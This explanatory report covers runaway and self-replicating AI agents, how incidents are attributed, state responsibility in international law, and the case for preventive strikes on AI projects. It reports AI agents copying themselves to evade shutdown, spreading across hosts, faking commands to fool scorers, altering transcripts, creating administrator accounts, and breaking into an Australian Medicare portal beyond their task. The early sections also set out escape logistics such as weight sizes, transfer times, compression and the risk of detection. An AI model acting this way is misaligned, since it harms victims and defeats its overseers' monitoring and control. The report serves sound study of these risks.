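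In its first published results, on five frontier models, AISI found that the models could rent computers from a cloud provider, write programs that spread by themselves, and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. AISI has since seen improvement, but "only in controlled, simplified environments". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the institute's view that models would probably fail in real conditions and that there was not yet evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously. Models have tried when a test gave them a reason. In one simulation, an older version of ChatGPT attempted to copy itself to another drive after learning that it faced a shutdown, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

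In May 2026, Palisade Research tested the whole process by telling models to break into computers and install working copies of themselves there. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, and that the researchers then stopped it. In repeated trials, the model succeeded 33% of the time.

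Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 81%, but it was installing Qwen rather than itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. Palisade had also planted security flaws in the target computers. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who did not take part, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

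An attacker with a 33% success rate is likely to succeed eventually if nobody interrupts it. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86%. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an isolated network, where individual attacks often failed but the worm kept spreading because other copies tried again.

Anthropic published newer results on 12 October 2026, on cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 (a larger model from the Chinese company Z.AI) and stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Qazinform's *Anthropic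 warns of self-replicating AI* adds that these larger models needed separate computing infrastructure, which defenders could switch off.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator," but the company calculated that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It called this a rough projection, and its experiments had made the devices easier than usual to get into.

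### What a runaway system would need

A runaway system would need to move its weights, and these files are large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up about 2,000. A connection that sends 100 megabits a second would need about 72 minutes to move the smaller file and 44 hours to move the larger. O'Reilly thinks an intruder who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every new host would almost certainly get caught.

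The copy then needs hardware that can run it. Every weight must fit in fast memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 advanced chips with 80 gigabytes each, and fast links between them. Few computers outside data centres meet these requirements. A household device may have only a few gigabytes of memory, although Qazinform reports that Anthropic got one model to run across 15 television boxes.

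The models that would be most dangerous if they escaped are also the hardest to move and hide. Developers can compress a model, though this often makes it less capable. At half a byte per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 14 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes to send. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each generation of models brings replication closer to being possible on cheap, ordinary hardware.

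A system that could not steal enough computing power would have to pay for it, and real agents have not been good at getting money. To publish its harmful software, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number. Anthropic reports that it tried several ways to raise money for a number and failed at all of them. It then found a free email provider that did not require one.

Staying hidden would probably be even harder. The agents at OpenAI used the package store so heavily that it broke down on 4 July, which led to their discovery the next day. At AISI, an agent sent data through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the unusual traffic set off the alarm. But in Anthropic's incidents, none of the victims the company reached had noticed an intruder.

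Agents have also begun to tamper with the records that people would use to find them. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, or about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied.

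A model might avoid most of these problems by staying in its developer's data centre. Its weights and the chips to run them are already there, and the developer pays for the electricity. On 19 July agents gained enough control of a cloud system at OpenAI to start privileged processes, and the next day staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A hidden copy inside a laboratory would be easier to set up than one on stolen computers abroad, and easier to shut down if the developer knew about it.

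### Could anyone remove a system that had spread?

No one has had to remove a self-sustaining population of AI systems, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary malicious software. Conficker, a self-copying program that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. A group of companies and researchers cut it off from its makers by blocking the web addresses it used, with help from internet registries in about a hundred countries. But the group could not remove the program from the infected computers, and it was still on hundreds of thousands of them years later.

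Police had more success in 2021 against Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. Eight countries together seized the servers that controlled it and used them to delete the program from victims' machines, but Emotet was back within a year. By contrast, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic has warned that a spreading AI system would have no central point where anybody could switch it off, and that it could work out how to enter unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware cannot do.

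Anthropic also expects such systems to spread slowly and to depend on poorly secured machines. If so, R might be only slightly above 1, and modest measures could bring it down. According to Qazinform, the company recommends securing devices better, watching for unusual traffic and isolating infected machines. But these measures depend on the owners. The maker of a cheap television box may never release a fix, and one country's laws cannot force owners in another to unplug theirs. If the system ran on an open-weight model, anyone with a copy could also release it again after a clean-up.

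The stronger remedies would do more harm to countries that had nothing to do with the escape. If the United States shut down cloud data centres to cut off a runaway system's computing power, foreign hospitals and banks that rent space there would lose their services too. The American order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 had a similar effect on a small scale. Cutting a country's international connections would interrupt trade and payments, and would not stop copies already inside the country.

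A government could instead release software to find and delete the copies. In 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia to remove another worm, Blaster, and repair the flaw that had let it in. Welchia spread so aggressively that it clogged networks. A modern version would have to enter and alter computers in other countries, perhaps including those in ministries and power stations. Unless the sender had asked permission first, those countries' governments would have good reason to treat the intrusion as an attack.

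## Accident or attack: finding the cause and the responsible state

A government that finds an intruder in its computers has to work out who or what is responsible. Another state may have ordered the intrusion to spy or prepare for sabotage, or criminals may have done it for money. Since 2026 governments have also had to consider that an AI agent may have broken in while working on something else, without anybody telling it to. A government that gets the cause wrong may respond in a way that does nothing to stop the intruder, such as threatening a rival over an agent that the rival's leaders have never heard of, or asking a software company to stop a foreign spy service.

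Attribution means establishing who or what carried out a cyber operation, and on whose behalf. Investigators usually combine technical traces, such as the addresses an intruder connected from and the hours it was active, with reports from spies and a judgement about who stood to gain. These clues are harder to interpret when the intruder is a runaway AI agent. It connects from commercial data centres, where hackers also rent machines, and it works at all hours. Spies have no plan to uncover, and the agent's choice of target may benefit nobody. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), summarising expert discussions, expects even short periods of AI autonomy to create new problems for attribution.

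Signs that an AI agent carried out an intrusion don't show whether it was an accident or a deliberate attack, because states use AI agents too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous espionage campaign and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Discovery of Autonomous AI Espionage Raises Legal and Regulatory Questions* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) contrasts such campaigns with the attack on Hugging Face, which apparently had no malicious person behind it. The two might look much the same from inside the victim's network. Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by a frontier laboratory, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

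### Weighing the evidence

Officials could use Bayes' rule to combine what they already believe with new evidence. Suppose an intruder worked for nine hours without a pause, tried thousands of small variations and left without taking anything valuable. To use invented numbers, the probability of this evidence might be 0.3 if a state was responsible, since spies sometimes automate their work, 0.05 if criminals were, since they usually take something valuable, and 0.9 if a runaway agent was.

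Suppose officials initially put the chances at 60% for a state, 35% for criminals and 5% for a runaway agent. They multiply each chance by the matching probability, which gives 0.18, 0.0175 and 0.045, then divide each result by the total, 0.2425, to get their new beliefs. The table compares these beliefs with those of officials who initially thought a runaway agent was more likely.

| Who did it | Probability of the evidence | Sceptical officials, before | After | Less sceptical officials, before | After |
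|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 0.3 | 60% | 74% | 50% | 43% |
| Criminals | 0.05 | 35% | 7% | 30% | 4% |
| A runaway agent | 0.9 | 5% | 19% | 20% | 52% |

The evidence fits a runaway agent three times as well as it fits a state, yet the sceptical officials end up more convinced than before that a state did it, because the evidence mainly counts against criminals. About half of the probability these officials take away from criminals goes to a state. The other officials reasoned from the same evidence and now think a runaway agent is slightly more likely than not, and both groups reasoned correctly.

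The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to start with a higher figure for runaway agents. How much higher is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many such intrusions go unnoticed. The rows of the table can also overlap, because a state may launch an agent that then exceeds its orders. Even at 74%, there is about one chance in four that retaliation would hit a government that had ordered nothing.

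### When an accident becomes a good excuse

Once officials find runaway agents believable, an attacker has a reason to imitate one. Suppose a state learns to make its attacks look exactly like an agent's mistakes, raising the 0.3 in the table to 0.9. The less sceptical officials would arrive at 70% for a state, 2% for criminals and 28% for an agent. The evidence would still count against criminals, but it would no longer help to tell a state attack from an accident, so the odds between those two would stay at 5 to 2. Instead of imitating an agent, an attacker could also give a real one a vague goal, release it near a rival's network and apologise afterwards.

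A guilty government can claim an accident as easily as an innocent one. In May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the US government announced that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. The lie failed because the Soviet Union held evidence that the Americans thought had been destroyed. In a case involving an AI agent, the accused state holds most of the best evidence on its own computers.

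People may also disbelieve a claim of accident even when it is true. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had chosen the wrong building, and it apologised and paid compensation. The Chinese government called the explanation unconvincing, and many people in China still think the bombing was deliberate.

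A claim that an incident was an accident becomes more believable if the accused government hands over evidence that would be hard to fake, such as a full record of the agent's instructions and actions that the victim can compare with its own logs. Suppose an innocent government could produce convincing records 70% of the time and a guilty one only 10%. Such records would multiply the odds of an accident by seven. For the less sceptical officials in the table, the odds that a runaway agent was responsible rather than a state would rise from 1.2 to 1 to about 8.4 to 1. But the records might also reveal how an unreleased model works, and METR found that agents had altered outputs in their own transcripts, so even a record supplied in good faith can be wrong.

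### The intrusion into Medicare's statistics portal

The first known case of an agent breaking into a government website happened in Australia in June 2026. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the Australian government later released. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

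Without an account or password, the agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, deleted anything or gave itself lasting access.

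Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of its models' past behaviour. OpenAI told no one in Australia for another 30 days. On 10 September it emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after the email arrived.

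Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 23 September in New York, while attending the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI said its models had been looking for answers on several Australian government sites and had taken actions the company did not intend. TechRadar names three other bodies the agents may have affected, including Victoria's health department. Within a week OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

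Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologised again and called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports. The company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. It had already done so the week before, when it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

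In November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a government review of the incident. Legislation planned for 2027 will create a regulator that can punish companies and will require them to report breaches and misbehaviour by their models, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

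Australia did not have to work out who had broken in, because the email that revealed the intrusion also identified the culprit. The confession was believable because it embarrassed OpenAI, it described a flaw that Australian technicians could find for themselves, and Australia had little reason to suspect its American ally of attacking a medical statistics page. But the technicians could confirm only that the flaw existed. The public evidence that nobody ordered the agent to exploit it comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

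### The same intrusion between enemies

Suppose an American company's agent enters the network of a Chinese electricity company in the same way, during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese engineers find the small test file before the American company has reviewed its records. The file looks to them like preparation for sabotage, because somebody has checked that they can write to the server and then done nothing more. They trace the connection to an American data centre. The American government truthfully says it knows nothing about it, but a guilty government would say the same. When the company emails an explanation two months later, the delay makes it look like a cover story.

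Officials in Beijing might have initially assigned a 90% probability to a state being responsible, 8% to criminals and 2% to a runaway agent. After seeing the same hypothetical evidence, they would assign about 92% to a state and 6% to an agent. They would want the agent's records, but the company might not dare to send an unreleased model's transcripts to China, and the US government might forbid it.

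If the agent ran on an open-weight model, there might be no company to admit responsibility. Suppose it broke into an American hospital's computers and investigators recognised the model as Chinese. The agent's operator could be anyone, and the Chinese developer would have no record of the operator's instructions.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

States have previously released programs that spread beyond their targets. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It also infected about 100,000 computers, many outside Iran, where it did little harm because its destructive part ran only when it detected the equipment it was designed to sabotage. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility.

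NotPetya was designed with much less care. In June 2017 it spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and some companies in Russia. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The program demanded a ransom, but paying it could not restore the files, so the demand was probably a disguise. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied it.

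Investigators could infer the purpose of Stuxnet and NotPetya by taking the programs apart. Stuxnet searched for particular equipment, which pointed to its target, and NotPetya's useless ransom demand suggested that its makers did not want money. But an AI agent chooses its actions as it goes, so two agents with the same instructions may attack different computers. The files an agent leaves behind may show how it got in but not why. To learn why, investigators need its instructions and written reasoning, which are usually on the operator's computers.

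Responsibility also differs, because whoever released NotPetya meant to attack somebody, even if not Maersk, whereas OpenAI apparently did not mean to attack anybody. A state's hacking agent could fall between these cases. An agent ordered to spy on a ministry might choose to get in through a hospital because that was the easiest route. Just Security, an online law journal, describes the incidents of 2026 as warnings that did fairly little harm, and raises the concern that losing control of a government's hacking agent could lead to escalation. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* reports that Australia is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities, so Australia may one day have to explain such a case itself.

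### When a company's act counts as the state's

Legal analysis usually starts with articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers therefore use "attribution" in a narrower sense than investigators do. Even when they know which company's agent broke in, lawyers must still ask whether the break-in counts as an act of the state.

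The acts of a state's own organs, such as its army or its ministries, always count, even if officials exceed their orders. A private company's acts count mainly in these cases:

- The law gives the company governmental powers, and it is using them (Article 5).
- The company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state afterwards acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

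A state is not responsible for a company's acts merely because it regulates or pays the company. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels but was not responsible for their abuses, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in question. On the public evidence, then, the Medicare intrusion was not an act of the United States. Britain is in a weaker position over its institute AISI, whose agents attacked outsiders during a test in July 2026, because AISI is part of the government. Britain could hardly escape responsibility by saying that the agents had disobeyed, although a victim would still have to show that Britain had broken an international obligation.

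Some philosophers worry that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recounts Robert Sparrow's argument that such weapons create a "responsibility gap". The rules on state responsibility partly close this gap, because a state can be legally responsible even if no individual is to blame. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses the possibility that a state is also responsible if it fails to ensure, while developing or buying a system, that the system complies with international law.

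### The disputed duty to prevent harm

A state may also be responsible for failing to stop a private company from causing harm abroad. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the resulting duty to take reasonable precautions "due diligence". France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan think this duty binds states in cyberspace, but the United States, Britain and Israel do not accept this. In 2015 a UN expert group listed a similar rule only as a voluntary norm.

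The word "knowingly" would be hard to apply in a case like Australia's. No public evidence suggests that the US government knew about the intrusion while it was happening. But every government has known since July 2026 that agents sometimes escape from tests, and lawyers disagree about whether knowing of a general risk is enough. Due diligence also requires only reasonable effort, so a state could meet this standard and still fail to prevent the harm. Nobody has settled how closely a reasonable government would watch a laboratory's training runs.

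### What a victim may do in return

A victim state may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. It may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, only against a state that has broken international law. States disagree about when a cyber intrusion breaks international law. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups. France and the African Union think that any unauthorised access by another state violates sovereignty. Most Western governments, along with the legal experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, think a violation requires damage, a loss of function or interference with a government's essential work. Britain doubts that there is a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position.

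The Medicare intrusion would have violated sovereignty under the French view if a state had ordered it, but probably not under the Tallinn Manual's. Nobody appears to have ordered it, so Australia had no wrongdoing state to take countermeasures against. A victim that takes countermeasures against a state that wasn't responsible breaks the law itself. The plea of necessity doesn't require a wrongdoing state, and it might let a government disable a runaway agent on foreign computers. But the danger must be grave and imminent, and Kurosaki describes the plea as narrow and contested.

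The UN Charter forbids states to use force but allows self-defence against an armed attack. Many governments judge a cyber operation by comparing its scale and effects with those of an attack with ordinary weapons. A cyber operation that opened a dam and flooded a town would probably qualify as an armed attack, but one that copied statistics would not. The first Tallinn Manual's experts considered Stuxnet a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. No government publicly treated NotPetya as an armed attack, despite its cost.

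AI has revived an argument about whether intention should matter. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law is moving towards judging effects, because it can be impossible to establish a state of mind behind an opaque system's actions. But Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. A rule based only on effects would be easier to apply quickly. It would also make it easier to call a deadly accident an armed attack, so it would matter even more whether a state was behind it.

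The International Court of Justice has asked for strong proof on that question. In 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one of its warships. In 2003 the court rejected the American claim of self-defence, calling the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A government that struck back with 74% confidence might well lose the same argument. But the judgment came fifteen years after the attack, and a frightened government might not think that far ahead.

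### Holding the company responsible

If no state is responsible, a victim may sue the company that developed the system. In the United States, the victim would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). Each incident makes later ones easier to foresee. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, and law firms say that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without anyone intending it to. The Tech Policy Press article proposes treating advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", a legal category for activities such as blasting, where a victim does not have to prove negligence.

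The Australian review suggested a new crime that would not require proof of intent. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a company would commit it by developing a model that does harm and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The government has so far agreed only to consider the proposal. Such a law could also help with attribution if companies kept better records to defend themselves, but it would be hard to enforce against a company in a hostile country.

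### RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people reacted to a much worse simulated crisis of this kind. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with players acting as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

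The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a runaway AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

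Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps could buy time for an investigation. But players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so a government might find it harder to wait for the findings if it knew little about what was happening.

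They wanted a quick way to find out whose agent it was and whether the attack was intentional. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. In a real crisis, a government might therefore have to rely on the company that caused the accident to explain it, and a foreign government would have good reason to doubt that explanation.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and most of the others were analysts. Nobody played the Chinese government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes related exercises that RAND Europe has since run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, but each of these also put players in the role of a single country's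 cabinet. The American scenario made the task easier in one respect by giving players the right answer after a week. In Australia, the prime minister's office took nine days to hear about an email that already contained the right answer.

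## The case for sabotage or preventive attack

The players in RAND's exercise were responding to an attack that had already happened, but a government that fears a rival's AI project might consider striking first. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that pre-emption may be lawful but prevention usually isn't.

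Some American analysts want their government to study sabotage or preventive attack. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, examines how AGI might affect competition with China. According to press accounts, Stokes urged the government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres could stop China from reaching AGI first. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

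The argument for a preventive attack has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival is close to building it.
3. By the time the danger is obvious, it will be too late to act.
4. An attack would stop the project.
5. The attack would cost less than the loss it prevented.

A state may also fear that its rival will lose control of the AI. The first premise then becomes that the system would probably escape and do enormous harm, and the other four premises stay the same.

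### Could AI give a decisive strategic advantage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes two levels of advantage a state could have over its rivals. With "subnuclear dominance", it could overpower them even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's essential services. With a "strategic monopoly", it could disable the deterrents too. Only the monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that to get such an advantage, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear.

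James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even a country made enormously rich by AI could safely conquer a nuclear-armed one. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy those cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

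To escape this, a state would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two survive. The attacker would need a 99.95% chance per weapon to have a 90% chance of destroying them all. It could never rehearse the whole operation, and the rival could add decoys or move its weapons at random. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons together, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary and thinks states can isolate these systems more thoroughly.

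Missile defence has a similar weakness. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country the way criminals smuggle drugs. If AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in large lakes.

Rendall and colleagues think such reasoning may have little value against a real superintelligence, and compare it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, no defence makes sense, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, immediately and by force. Racing for such powers would not make sense either, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. The strongest version of the first premise therefore also gives a state reason to close its own laboratories.

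A strategic monopoly looks unlikely against a state that has a well-hidden nuclear force and time to adapt it. A smaller advantage is more plausible. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its rival considers less than vital, and better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But a state should accept less risk to prevent such a loss than to prevent its own destruction. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, partly because of the American nuclear deterrent.

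Mueller considers leaders' beliefs about AGI more important to stability than its actual effects. A leader who wrongly expected a rival to gain a monopoly would have the same reason to attack as one who was right.

### Is the rival close, and would waiting be too late?

The second and third premises are hard to satisfy at the same time. An attack early in a project might do lasting damage, but there is little evidence at that stage that the project will succeed. As the evidence grows, less time is left to act.

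How much time a rival has to act depends mostly on how fast AI could improve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old speed, and a rival that waited for proof might never catch up.

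Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thought economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it. AGI may arrive sooner than he expected, but his point about adoption doesn't depend on the date. If adoption takes years, a rival still has time after the first AGI appears to copy it, adapt its own weapons or bargain. The third premise therefore holds only if capability leaps very quickly and a state can quickly turn the result into military power.

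A state that is behind may also prefer to steal its rival's technology rather than destroy it. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to be better at using it. Sabotaging the American project would then deprive China of something it hoped to copy.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways pressure for preventive war could arise. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible because a state that already had AGI would know what it could do and might have new weapons to attack with, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over a machine that did not yet exist. If they are right, the country with more reason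 to fear an attack late in the race may be the one that is behind. Their conclusion rests on political reasoning about scenarios, since no state has yet had AGI.

The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that experts who persuade officials that powerful AI is coming may make a preventive attack more likely, but that without such warnings officials will be unprepared if the technology does arrive.

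### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

In the 1970s Iraq bought a nuclear reactor, Osirak, from France. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, damaged parts of it in a French warehouse before delivery. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly before it was due to start working, without losing a plane. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

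The bombing of Osirak destroyed a reactor, but it seems to have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb and better at hiding the work. For years many people considered the attack a clear success, but evidence that emerged after the 1991 Gulf War cast doubt on that. The reactor had been poorly suited to making material for bombs, and the French technicians and international inspectors there would probably have noticed an attempt. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. By a common estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

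In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt it. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's government to do nothing in response. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Inspectors could not establish afterward what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the following March the United States and Iran were in conflict again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

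None of these targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. When the target had such weapons, or was about to get them, would-be attackers held back. The Kennedy administration considered crippling China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union, which was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

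Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites, something it had earlier declined to help with. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Americans signaled that they disapproved. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was serious or wanted to frighten China into talks on the border. Mao Zedong took the threat seriously enough that Chinese leaders left Beijing in October.

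China returned to talks, so the threat achieved something. But China also kept its nuclear weapons, dug a huge number of shelters and moved closer to the United States, partly out of fear of the Soviet Union. An attack would have been risky, because Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every Chinese bomb, and even if they destroyed them all, they might have faced a long war with the world's most populous country. Anyone considering bombing American or Chinese data centres today would face the same two problems.

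An AI project is in some ways harder to destroy than a nuclear one. A bombed reactor has to be rebuilt, but an AI developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and move its work to another data centre. The people who made the model may also be elsewhere during an attack. Suppose that any one of five data centres could finish a project, and that an attack on each has an independent 80% chance of success. All five attacks have to succeed, so the chance of stopping the project is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

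### A rule for deciding

The premises fit together in a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the feared outcome will happen if nobody interferes, q the chance that an attack would prevent an outcome that was otherwise coming, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of the attack. A state should attack only if

p × q × L > C

If L = 100 and q = 0.3, the attack is worth 30p. If the attack costs 20, it is worthwhile only when p is above 20/30, or 0.67. If it costs 5, p only has to be above 5/30, or 0.17.

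| Kind of attack | q | C | Attack only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly, such as missiles | 0.3 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Cheaper, such as covert sabotage | 0.3 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Very cheap and unlikely to work | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

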